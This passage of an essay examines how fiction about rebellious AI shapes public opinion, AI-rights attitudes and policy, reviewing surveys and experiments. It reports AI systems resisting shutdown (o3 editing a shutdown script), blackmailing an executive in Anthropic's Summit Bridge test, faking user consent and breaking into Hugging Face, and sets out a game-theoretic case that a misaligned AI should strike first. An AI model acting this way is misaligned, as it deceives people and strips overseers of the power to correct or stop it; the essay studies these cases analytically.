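American opinion is more favourable to AI rights than these laws are. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 37.2 per cent of 1,232 adults in the nationally representative AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey agreed in late 2021 with granting legal rights to sentient robots or AIs, and 38 per cent agreed in 2023. That change is far too small to distinguish from chance, although ChatGPT had been released in between and general moral concern for AI had risen significantly.

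In 2023, 69 per cent also supported banning sentient AI. The two figures add up to 107 per cent, so if they apply to the same public, at least about 7 per cent of people must hold both views, and as many as 38 per cent could.

People can consistently support both a ban on sentient AI and rights for it, because a ban concerns whether anyone should create one and rights concern how to treat one that already exists. Someone can want to stop breeders producing dogs that struggle to breathe and still expect a vet to treat the ones already born. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a ban on developing sentient AI because he fears it would suffer. Other people want a ban because they feel threatened, and that feeling also grew between 2021 and 2023. Someone who says "yes" to a ban may therefore pity a robot like Radius or fear him.

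"Legal rights" can also mean very different things. Anthis and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Gabriel Lima and others asked people about eleven possible rights for AI. Most respondents rejected nearly all of them, including free speech and the right to enter contracts, but they favoured protection from cruel treatment. Support rose when the researchers corrected misconceptions, and rose most when they gave examples of non-humans that already have legal rights. Telling people that companies have legal rights may therefore increase support for AI rights more than showing them a film about a persecuted android, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

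Support is lower when the question is about personhood. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 1,061 American adults, 33 per cent thought that at least some sentient AIs should count as persons, and 35 per cent would let them bring lawsuits in some cases. Both figures were the lowest among nine groups, which included animals, companies and people not yet born. Yet respondents, on average, rated the legal protection sentient AI should have at 50 out of 100, about twice the protection they thought it had.

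A state could satisfy both majorities by refusing personhood to AI but punishing cruelty to any system that turned out to be able to suffer, as it does with animals. Idaho's statute allows this because it rules out only personhood. Ohio's bill would make it much harder, because a court could not easily find cruelty to something the law had declared non-sentient for all purposes.

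## Do liberation stories make a misbehaving AI seem sympathetic?

Many viewers of *Blade Runner* pity Roy Batty even though he kills his maker. Having learned to pity him, they might also pity a real AI system that deceived its developers or sabotaged an attempt to switch it off. If enough of them did, governments might find it harder to control such systems.

For liberation stories to make a misbehaving AI seem sympathetic, they must lead people to see minds in real machines, and seeing a mind in a machine must make them care more about what happens to it. That concern must then lead them to excuse deception or resistance to shutdown, and excusing this behavior must change which policies they support. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence, but psychologists have tested parts of it, usually with short descriptions or real robots instead of films.

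### Seeing a mind in a machine

For *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 AI systems and other entities, and judged ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. A liberation story therefore has plenty of room to raise people's estimates, but it must overcome a lot of scepticism to do so.

Telling people that a machine can feel does little to convince them. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes a study in which Caviola and Ladak asked participants to imagine a video call in the year 2200 with Emma, a warm and friendly colleague. Participants then learned that Emma was an AI and that experts unanimously agreed she had real feelings. Seventy per cent still thought an ant was more sentient. In other versions, Emma had a lifelike body, a digital copy of a human brain or a year of regular contact with the participant,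 but none of these made much difference. Caviola suggests that people may struggle to imagine what meeting such a machine would be like. A good actor playing Emma might be more persuasive than a very short story about her.

Less ambitious descriptions can lead people to attribute more of a mind to a robot, at least on a screen. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) showed 77 people online a picture of Nao, a small humanoid robot. Some read a description that played up its mind, and others read the same facts worded to play it down. The first group rated the robot's mental capacities about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher. Videos of Nao waving, nodding and saying "we" had a similar effect on other participants, although 170 of the 232 people who completed that survey failed its attention checks.

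The effects disappeared when people solved a puzzle with a real Nao. Wallkötter and colleagues tentatively suggest that a real encounter is harder to manipulate because a video shows only part of it. If they are right, films should matter most to people who have never used the technology. That fits the interviews with Budapest students, who relied less on films for their picture of AI once they had used ChatGPT.

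*Regarding the Robot Perspective*, a small pilot by Warstat-Willms, is one of the few studies to use actual fiction. Participants read excerpts from Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, whose narrator is an artificial companion to a sick girl, and from Jeanette Winterson's *The Stone Gods*. Some read versions told from the robot's point of view and others from a human's. Readers of the human's version reported more empathy for robots, while readers of the robot's version reported more willingness to help them. Point of view did not affect how human-like readers thought robots were.

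The pilot compared two ways of telling a robot story, so it can't show the effect of reading one instead of something else. Klara is also devoted to the girl and never rebels. Fiction about machines may also move readers less, since the 200 readers in *Empathy for the inanimate* found stories with inanimate characters less emotionally engaging than stories with living ones.

### From a mind to moral concern

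There is better evidence that people care more about a machine if they think it has a mind. A review summarised by Anthis and colleagues found that people showed more moral concern for an AI when they perceived it as having a mind, autonomy or a human-like appearance, or when it responded verbally to harm.

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about an imaginary AI assistant called Corion. In some versions Corion could choose its own goals, in some it could feel pleasure and have moods, and in others it could do both or neither. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. This resembles a short liberation story, except that Corion doesn't rebel.

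In the experiment that varied only sentience, describing Corion as having feelings raised people's ratings of how much of a mind it had by about 45 points on a 100-point scale. Agreement that fairness applies to AI rose by only about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7. In standard deviations, this rise was about an eighth of the rise in perceived mind.

| Effect of describing Corion as sentient | 256 people | 741 people | 1,451 people |
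|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that fairness applies to AI | Up | Up | Up |
| Belief that AI deserves respectful treatment | No clear change | Up | Up |
| Belief that AI may harm people | Up | No clear change | No clear change |
| Support for bans on advanced AI | Up | Down | No clear change |

In the smallest experiment, reading about a sentient AI made people both more morally concerned for AI and more wary of it. The larger experiments confirmed only the increase in moral concern. Autonomy alarmed people more consistently than sentience did. In all three experiments that varied it, describing Corion as autonomous made people think AI was more harmful, and it generally raised moral concern too. The hero of a liberation story usually has feelings and a will of its own, so such a story may well make people both kinder to machines and more afraid of them.

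People can also be kind to machines without believing that they feel anything. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked 101 people to hit a small insect-like toy robot with a mallet. Those given no story hesitated for 3.5 seconds on average. Those who had just read that the robot was called Frank, was friendly and liked the colour red hesitated for 5.4 seconds. A third of the participants instead read about a nameless "object" that had got out of the building the week before and had been "behaving oddly ever since", and they hesitated for 6.1 seconds.

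The nameless object's very short story was about a machine that escapes and misbehaves. It gave the object no feelings or personality, yet it made people hesitate at least as long as Frank's story did. Some of the hesitation may have come from wariness or confusion, and the differences were barely statistically significant. But people who scored high on a test of compassion hesitated longer, so pity probably played a part.

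Caviola and Allen found stronger evidence that people can care about an AI without believing it can suffer. They had participants play a three-round game with a chatbot. In each round, participants could earn a small bonus by "harming" the AI, which then described its suffering at length and begged them to stop. If they refrained, it thanked them. *Moral Concern for AI* reports that 498 Americans harmed it in only 1.4 of the three rounds on average. Caviola puts the average at 1.8 rounds, and adds that participants' ratings of the AI's capacity to suffer rose only from 9.5 to 15.1 out of 100. Many said that harming it was "just wrong" or a sign of bad character.

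So a liberation story might influence people without changing their view of machines, by teaching them that a decent person doesn't hurt something that begs. The bonus was small, though, so players in this game gave up little by acting decently.

*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments on how people respond to robots that look and behave exactly like humans. In one, participants saw photographs of human beings and felt less comfortable about interacting with the person pictured if they thought it was a robot. Later experiments traced the discomfort to a belief that robots lack qualities such as consciousness and a soul because they are not biological.

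In the final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues described the robots as workers in hazardous places. People then thought the robots less able to understand harm and showed less moral concern for them. People likewise think kangaroos less capable of suffering if a researcher has labelled them food. The replicants in *Blade Runner* and the robots in *R.U.R.* are made for dangerous labour. A film shows its audience that labour from the worker's side, but viewers who depend on real robots for such work would have a motive to resist seeing it that way.

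Studies of stories about other groups have found mixed results. *The effect of narratives on attitudes toward animal welfare and pro-social behaviour* (Petterson, Currie and colleagues) reports that a fictional story about a monkey did not significantly increase concern for animal welfare among 363 participants. *Preaching to the Choir and Beyond* (2022) reports that an undocumented immigrant's memoir softened attitudes more than a factual text did, and that in some cases the effect lasted at least a month. Unlike films about machines, the memoir had the advantages of being true and having a human subject.

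### Excusing a machine that resists

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, psychologists in Germany, staged a scene rather like HAL's shutdown in *2001*. They had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions about their tastes. A voice over a loudspeaker then told the participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot cried out that it was scared and begged them not to.

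Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 (30 per cent) left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 (2 per cent) who heard no plea. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Among those who switched the robot off, the plea roughly doubled the average hesitation, from 4.7 to 10 seconds.

Horstmann and colleagues also varied the robot's personality. With some people it joked and talked about itself, and with others it stuck to the task. This part of the experiment was the most like a story, because it gave people time to get to know a character, but the robot's personality had no significant effect on whether they switched it off. People took longest to switch the robot off when it had been businesslike and then suddenly begged, perhaps because the plea was unexpected.

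Some of the 13 who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, worried about pressing the wrong thing, or pointed out that they had been free to choose. Still, 70 per cent of those who heard the plea switched the robot off. People also tend to obey authority even when they pity a robot. In an earlier experiment by Christoph Bartneck and others, every participant followed instructions to give a robot the maximum electric shock, though many felt uncomfortable.

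The larger problem is that Nao had done nothing wrong. It asked to stay on but left the decision to the person, and leaving it on had no downside. An AI system that rewrites the shutdown command takes that decision away. A person can grant Nao's request out of courtesy, but excusing the AI's sabotage means accepting that it was entitled to overrule its operators.

Misconduct may reduce people's sympathy for a machine. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found, in an experiment with 720 people, that an AI's immoral acts reduced the moral concern participants thought it deserved. Participants also thought less of other AIs of the same kind.

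Psychologists usually divide a mind into the capacity to feel, which leads people to pity a creature, and the capacity to plan and act, which leads people to blame it. Describing Corion as sentient made it seem more autonomous, so a story that persuades people a machine can suffer may also persuade them that it is responsible for its actions. People already find some AI fairly responsible. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, participants held a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

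A liberation story can counter this by giving the AI a grievance. Batty is plainly responsible for killing his maker, but viewers can blame him and still think the maker deserved it. Whether they would think the same way about a real system depends on whether they think it has a grievance. None of these experiments tested that.

### "Sydney", GPT-4o and a petition

People have campaigned for real AI systems, including some that had misbehaved. The question is whether stories or their own attachment to the system moved them.

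The closest real case to a rebel AI with sympathisers is the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, known by its internal name, Sydney. It insulted and threatened some users, and told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and wanted to be alive. When Microsoft limited the length of conversations, some users responded with the slogan "Free Sydney".

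Few of the people posting the slogan can have had time to grow attached to Sydney, because Microsoft imposed the limits within about ten days of the launch. Fiction is a more plausible influence. The slogan treats the chatbot as a prisoner, and Roose had invited a dramatic reply by asking about its "shadow self". Sydney was also trained on a vast amount of human text, which must have included stories about machines that long to be free. But many of the posts were probably jokes, and nobody seems to have surveyed the people who wrote them.

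Users' attachment to GPT-4o explains the campaign for it much better than liberation stories do. When OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, many people had been using it for over a year, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, then retired it in February 2026. Users of Replika, an AI companion app, had reacted similarly when its maker removed the app's erotic features. Caviola notes that many reported distress and compared the relationship to a real romance.

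Fiction played a part in how OpenAI sold GPT-4o. On launch day, chief executive Sam Altman posted the single word "her", the title of a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system. The post may have suggested to some users what kind of relationship to expect. The model had not fought its developers, but OpenAI had withdrawn one update because it made the model flatter people excessively. Users who defended GPT-4o were therefore defending a model with a known fault, though many of them enjoyed that fault.

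A Change.org petition called "Treat AI better" does concern resistance to shutdown. In June 2025 its organiser posted an update, announcing in the headline that AI has "survival instincts just like you" and had begun to break free from human control. Below the headline was *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control* (Rosenblatt, 2025), a newspaper article by the head of an AI company. It reported that in 79 of 100 trials, OpenAI's o3 model edited a script meant to shut it down. When the researchers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, it still disobeyed 7 per cent of the time.

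Rosenblatt wanted more money for alignment research because getting AI to accept being switched off was an unsolved problem. He had also written about survival instincts, comparing the models to animals that evolved to avoid predators, but the organiser added "just like you", which turned a warning into a claim of kinship. The testers suggested instead that training on mathematics and coding problems may reward a model for getting around obstacles. Neither the headline nor the article cites a film, and Rosenblatt says that "this isn't science fiction anymore". The update also gives no sign of personal attachment to o3. The organiser already wanted people to treat AI better and used the news to support that view.

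### From sympathy to policy

Even people who sympathise with a machine may not vote or campaign differently. The best evidence on this comes from Pauketat and colleagues' experiments with the AI Corion. Describing Corion as sentient raised support for bans on advanced AI in the first experiment, lowered it in the second and made no difference in the third, which had the largest sample. Describing it as autonomous never changed support for bans, even though it made AI seem more harmful.

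Support for a ban is also an awkward measure of sympathy, since the AIMS survey suggests that some Americans want both a ban on sentient AI and legal rights for it. It would be better to ask whether a government should be able to shut down a particular system, which is close to what Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act proposes. Pauketat and colleagues didn't ask this. Caviola suggests that people who believe in AI sentience might befriend more AIs and still not treat the issue as important when they vote.

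### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to a liberation story and then asked them to judge a misaligned act by an AI system. The closest research uses *Detroit: Become Human* (2018), a video game in which the player controls androids who may revolt against their owners. *Kill or Spare* studied 101 people who played the game for about 55 minutes and each made up to 13 moral decisions. They generally preferred to act morally, but they all played the same game and made these decisions within it.

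University of Waterloo researchers found in *Real-Life Morals in Gaming* that people used their real-life values to make decisions in *Detroit*, so a player who spares an android may have been sympathetic from the start. Boch's *From Pixels to Principles* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect of a game's story by investigating how android characters in narrative games influence moral judgements and attitudes to AI systems, though a general attitude to AI is different from a judgement about a particular system that lied.

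A proper test would randomly assign people to watch *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator*, a film about a robot that never rebels, or a film with no robots. A few days later, half of each group would read a report of an AI system that deceived its developers and disabled its off switch. They would say how much of a mind they thought it had, how much they blamed it, whether the developers should shut it down, and who should have the power to order that. The researchers would repeat the questions a month later. The other half of each group would read about a human employee who did something comparable, because a film about slavery might make people more forgiving of rebels in general.

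This experiment would be expensive. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups takes about 400 people in each, so the four films would need 1,600 viewers and, at two hours a film, 3,200 hours of viewing. The true effect could easily be smaller. If *Blade Runner* raised people's estimates of AI minds by half a standard deviation, and moral concern rose by an eighth of that, as it did with Corion, concern would rise by about 0.06 standard deviations. Detecting that would take roughly 4,000 people in each group. Any effect on blame or policy would probably be even smaller, unless the film affects them directly, for example by teaching people that slaves may rebel.

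### Rights and the off switch

AI safety researchers disagree about whether rights for AI would be dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, warns that granting AI rights could stop people from shutting systems down. He says advanced models already show signs of self-preservation in tests. If the law gave such a model a right to go on existing, its developers might need a court's permission to turn it off.

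Caviola describes two ways mistaken sympathy could add to the danger. People who think an AI is sentient might object to training it to share human values because they see this as brainwashing. A misaligned system could also try to gain more freedom by persuading people that it suffers, though the game with the begging chatbot suggests that it might not have to convince them.

The best reply to Bengio is that an AI could have some rights without having others. The law can forbid cruelty to dogs and still let a vet put down a dangerous one. Switching off an AI system is also less final than killing an animal, because its developers can keep a copy and restart it later. A law could therefore protect an AI from cruel treatment, or require its owners to preserve a copy, without limiting anyone's power to stop it. Bengio's side can answer that granting one right tends to lead to others, as Hoel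 and Aguirre fear, and that even a weak legal claim could delay a shutdown in an emergency. But Caviola notes that if AI systems can suffer and people wrongly deny it, the victims could number in the billions.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that giving AIs certain rights would make people safer. They begin with a misaligned AI that is strong enough to fight back. People have a reason to shut it down because it uses resources for ends they don't want. The AI can work this out, so it has a reason to strike first. A table with invented payoffs shows the problem. The first number in each box is the payoff for people and the second is the payoff for the AI.

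| Invented payoffs | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave the AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People try to shut it down | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. People score one point more by trying to shut the AI down, whatever it does, and the AI likewise scores higher by attacking, whatever people do. Each side ends up with 1 point when both could have had 3.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be switched off would prevent conflict between AIs and people. Such a right helps the AI only at people's expense, so the AI would expect them to break the promise when it became inconvenient. They propose instead that AIs have rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then sell a cure for a disease, for example, in return for computing power. If trade raised the payoff from peace to 5 for each side, attacking a peaceful partner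 would bring only 4. The AI would also have property to lose, so the threat of a fine could deter it.

This argument doesn't depend on pity or on the AI having feelings. It would apply more readily to Skynet than to a gentle machine like Klara, because Klara threatens no one. Salib and Goldstein are also closer to Bengio than their conclusions suggest, since they too think a right not to be switched off is a poor basis for safety. They would still have to say whether an AI that can sue for damages could sue over a shutdown.

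Even with trade, either side does better to attack if it expects an attack, scoring 1 instead of 0, so peace requires trust. People might be tempted to confiscate the AI's wealth once it had accumulated enough, although they would lose the benefits of future trade. The most serious objection is that the AI might eventually be able to produce for itself everything it used to buy. Trade would then no longer make peace worth more than attack, and the AI's property would already have made it more powerful. Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore suits a period in which AI systems can resist shutdown but still want something that only people can provide.

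## What have these stories put on the policy agenda, and what have they kept off it?

Critics of rebellion fiction disagree about what is wrong with it. Opponents of AI regulation say the stories make legislators worry about machines that will never exist. Researchers who study biased software complain that the stories draw attention away from harm AI already does. Some people who fear losing control of AI also dislike the stories, because anything that resembles *The Terminator* is easy to laugh off. In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic said such stories may have taught its own model to misbehave.

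### Inflated dangers and bad rules

After Biden signed his executive order on AI, an opinion writer for Fox News wanted fictional AIs to "stay in that molten pit" and out of policy debates. The phrase refers to the end of *Terminator 2*, when the heroic machine sinks into molten metal so that nobody can recover its chip. The writer was wary of regulation in general, and cited an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030.

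Fiction does the damage the writer fears only if stories make people overestimate a danger, policymakers act on that fear, and the resulting rules are worse for it. Experiments offer only modest support for the first condition. Pictures of Skynet and Ultron did not by themselves change Americans' support for AI, and a reminder of killer-robot films affected only devoted fans. Anyone who calls a fear exaggerated also needs some idea of the true risk, and experts disagree widely about that.

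Neither of the writer's two examples proves that policymakers act on fiction. Biden was already worried about AI when he watched *Dead Reckoning*, and his staff spent months on his executive order on AI. The writer accused Blumenthal of equating fiction with fact in his opening statement of July 2023, but Blumenthal was saying that the danger was real. The writer also found it unclear which scenario Blumenthal had in mind, though in the same statement he described an AI that resists being turned off and one that starts a nuclear response by mistake.

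The writer also objected that fictional AIs run on energy and materials that don't exist. This is true of the shape-shifting assassin in *Terminator 2*, but not of HAL, whose trouble came from conflicting instructions. The writer added that comparing fictional AI with real AI is like comparing a teddy bear to a grizzly, a poorly chosen analogy because it makes real AI the dangerous one.

A lawyer can argue more carefully that if decades of stories about murderous computers have taught audiences to distrust AI, legislators should allow for that bias before they pause AI development or license advanced models. A moratorium may be hard to lift because people tend to prefer the status quo, and licences may slow innovation and make a country less competitive.

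Those burdens deserve attention, but they would be the same if nobody had ever filmed a killer robot. A licence that takes two years to obtain delays a new cancer test just as long whether legislators were influenced by *The Terminator* or by Yoshua Bengio's writing. To show that fiction leads to bad rules, a critic needs a bad rule that can be traced to a story, and there doesn't seem to be a well-documented one. The European Parliament's proposal for electronic persons is the most likely candidate, but it was a response to a gap in liability law and never became law. A film can also draw attention to a real danger. When Reagan asked about *WarGames* in 1983, outsiders could break into government computers by telephone.

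Steven Greenhut, a columnist at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes AI legislation too. In *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI*, published on 18 September 2026, he predicts that California's new chatbot laws will mostly produce lawsuits and protect big companies from start-ups. But he treats the danger as real. He cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, which had documented 1,664 incidents of AI slipping out of control in 2026. In one, an AI inserted fake messages into a conversation to simulate the user's consent, then told the user that the user had written them. The total gives little indication of how serious the incidents were, but Greenhut thinks the group's report reads like the scene before Skynet becomes self-aware.

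He argues against regulation on the grounds that legislators who struggle to modernise the Department of Motor Vehicles' computers cannot control systems that baffle their own creators. This argument is about the competence of governments, so someone could accept it and still take *The Terminator* completely seriously as a warning.

### Bias, surveillance and jobs

Timnit Gebru wants more regulation of AI but objects to talk of an apocalypse. When the open letter calling for a pause appeared in March 2023, she and three colleagues replied that AI was already doing harm, and that the people and companies deploying it were responsible. They listed worker exploitation and the concentration of power among the harms, and thought it dangerous to be distracted by imagined disasters.

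They were criticizing the letter, not science fiction. To blame fiction as well, a critic has to show that stories make a machine revolt more prominent, that this draws attention away from present harms, and that policymakers neglect those harms as a result. *The Terminator* does seem a poor guide to biased hiring software, which has no villain to destroy, but some rebellion fiction does deal with present harms. Čapek's robots put people out of work, and in the European Parliament's 2017 debate Jiří Maštálka mentioned *R.U.R.* and then turned immediately to the jobs of Czech workers.

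*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes several versions of the distraction argument. In one version, warnings of extinction make AI sound powerful, which attracts hype and investment that distract from the harm AI does now. A simpler explanation, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the speed of development then caused the warnings. More investment also need not distract from present harms. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from those harms, but adds that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

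*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is still the best evidence against the distraction argument. The study consisted of three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme in Zurich. Warnings of catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less alert to present dangers, so people can apparently worry about both, at least in the short term.

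People can worry about several AI risks at once, but government agencies have limited staff. If an agency with 20 investigators assigns eight to testing models for loss of control, it has 12 left for complaints about biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes a similar distinction. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap", and notes that the experiments leave open questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review adds that treating AI as human-like may make imagined machine minds more vivid, but that its role in any distraction needs more research.

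The political record gives some reason to doubt that attention to remote dangers usually displaces attention to present harms. Biden's order dealt with both faked voices and models that might evade human control. Bernie Sanders raised the possibility of human extinction in his February 2026 speech, then spent much longer on jobs. Either man might have done more about present harms if he had ignored the remote ones, but nobody can check.

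### "It's not the Terminator"

People who take the risk of losing control of AI seriously also complain about fiction. They say the public associates the danger with *The Terminator*, a film about time travel and metal skeletons, so a politician can mention the film without addressing the evidence. Politicians do contrast AI with *The Terminator*, but it is harder to show that their audiences would have listened more carefully without the comparison.

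David Sacks, a technology investor who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued in August 2025 that the doom predicted by science fiction had not come to pass (Lichtenberg, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, *Fortune*, 2025). That November, on a podcast by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, *David Sacks*, 2025), he said of the main danger, "It's not the Terminator; it's 1984," as Analytics Insight reported. He meant AI that lies to people and rewrites history to suit those in power, according to DeSoto's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*. His evidence included the inaccurate pictures of America's founding fathers that Google's Gemini model produced in 2024.

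Sacks also argued from fiction, but he replaced *The Terminator* with *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, a novel about a government rather than a machine. This changed the remedy as well as the threat. Someone who pictures Skynet wants developers to prove that they can switch a system off, while someone who pictures Big Brother wants to stop officials and companies from dictating what AI systems tell people. The two dangers are compatible, since an AI that distorts history for its owners could also escape their control, though Orwell's novel offers no evidence about whether it would.

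Officials also played down the danger with arguments that did not depend on films. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes Vice President JD Vance telling a Paris summit in February 2025 that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". Sacks had complained of a "doomer industrial complex" that used fear to win favourable regulation.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, treated the threat of killer robots as a reason for America to build them first, the opposite of the usual conclusion. After Elon Musk told him there was a 20 per cent chance of AI annihilating humanity within a decade, Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese" (Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). His joke recalls the protective Terminator that Watts and Bode found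 in American papers at the Geneva talks.

A Senate Commerce subcommittee chaired by Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help" on 3 March 2026. The political news service Legis1, in *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026), interpreted the hearing as a deliberate attempt to move the debate away from doomsday. In its announcement, *Senator Budd Announces Subcommittee Hearing on March 3rd*, the Senate Commerce Committee promised "real-world AI success stories" and a discussion of how AI could create jobs and improve lives.

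Senator Ted Budd's prepared remarks for a subcommittee hearing on AI deployment cover medicine, factories and competition with China, and the worries he acknowledged were about jobs, children and communities (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Senator Budd Chairs Subcommittee Hearing to Evaluate Innovative Deployment of AI*, 2026). In Nimitz Tech's question-by-question summary (2026), senators asked about shipbuilding, apprenticeships, privacy and medical data, but not about killer-robot films or machines escaping control.

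Damion Shelton, whose company makes humanoid robots, had the best opportunity to mention *The Terminator*, but in his written testimony he quoted *Peter Pan* instead, to argue that automation had transformed work before (Shelton, 2026). He did say that safety often lags behind technical ability, and he warned of a security flaw in a Chinese robot that would let someone take it over remotely. Muro (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, described public pessimism as being about automation, jobs and data centres.

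The Senate panel spent a session on AI without discussing loss of control, but nothing in the hearing shows that *The Terminator* was the reason, because nobody used the film to dismiss the subject. The choice of witnesses is a better explanation, since three of the four came from companies selling AI or robots. Budd also asked why forecasts that AI would eliminate radiologists had been wrong and what that implied for other predictions. Failed forecasts give senators a reason for scepticism that is unrelated to films.

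The hearing doesn't fit the distraction argument well either. Jobs came up repeatedly, and Tammy Baldwin, the panel's senior Democrat, raised privacy, unreliable systems and the lack of human oversight. Nobody talked about a machine revolt, so if some present harms got too little time, enthusiasm for AI was the more likely cause.

### Did the incidents of 2026 change the argument?

The White House had begun to take advanced models more seriously before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector, and chief of staff Susie Wiles was receptive. But his concern was the security of banks, which a model could threaten without having aims of its own. Sacks had also left the White House for an advisory council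 earlier in the year, which may explain some of the change in tone.

The dismissals continued after the July incident. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), published two days after OpenAI admitted that the models were its own, reported that Jensen Huang was warning Washington not to fall for "science fiction" fear of AI. Nvidia's chief scientist had told senators much the same in 2023, and the company still has a commercial interest in the message. Critics also suspect the leading AI developers of using safety campaigns to protect their market position.

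By September, Cruz had joined Amy Klobuchar and John Thune in working on an AI safety bill. He may still prefer American killer robots to Chinese ones, and he could support the bill for many reasons. Greenhut's column is clearer evidence of a shift, because he admits that the incidents resemble the film and still opposes regulation. Writers like him now find it harder to call loss of control imaginary because of the incidents, but they can argue as easily as before that the government should stay out of it.

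### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

Anthropic's best-known safety test reads like a short menace story. An AI system monitoring email at Summit Bridge, an invented company, discovers that an executive called Kyle Johnson is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of trials, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent. The researchers had supplied the threat, the secret and the means to use it, so these figures don't measure how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. Anthropic says it has not seen any blackmail in ordinary use.

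A member of Anthropic's alignment team told a journalist that the point of the story was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). This is good first-hand evidence of the aim, but not of any effect on policymakers. Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act did later cite laboratory tests in which models resisted oversight, but no films.

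On 8 May 2026, Anthropic published an explanation of the blackmail. The explanation depends on how developers train a model like Claude. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, the developer uses examples and rewards to teach it how to behave. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) asked in *Teaching Claude Why* whether post-training had accidentally encouraged blackmail or had merely failed to remove an existing tendency.

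Anthropic's public account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that researchers ran a reduced version of post-training on a smaller model. If this training had been teaching blackmail, the model's misbehaviour should have increased, but it fell slightly and then levelled off. The researchers concluded that the tendency to blackmail came mainly from pretraining. Almost all of Claude 4's alignment training had consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas the blackmail test let the model act on its own by sending email.

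Kutasov and colleagues think that in such unfamiliar situations the model treats the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and continues it the way stories about AI usually go. They found some support for this in a test that offered Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Its safety training seems partly tied to the Claude character, though the model still misbehaved quite often under that name.

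### Stories about well-behaved AI

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of extra training. The first three rows of the table give the average misbehaviour rate across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The last row covers only blackmail, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

| Extra training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of good behaviour in situations like the tests | 22% | 15% |
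| Similar examples with reasoning about ethics | 22% | 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Claude's principles, plus stories about good AIs | 65% | 19% |

The principles come from what Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, a statement of how the model should behave and why. An AI model wrote the stories. One set contained about 12,000 stories, probably averaging around 2,000 words each. In them, AI characters set boundaries, coped with self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, and the narrator described the characters' thoughts as well as their actions. Adding these stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

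The new stories improved Claude's conduct even in situations they never mentioned, and none of them was specifically about blackmail. This is what should happen if Claude's misbehaviour came from its expectations of how AI characters act, and the stories changed those expectations. Kutasov and colleagues are not sure which ingredient mattered, and think that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

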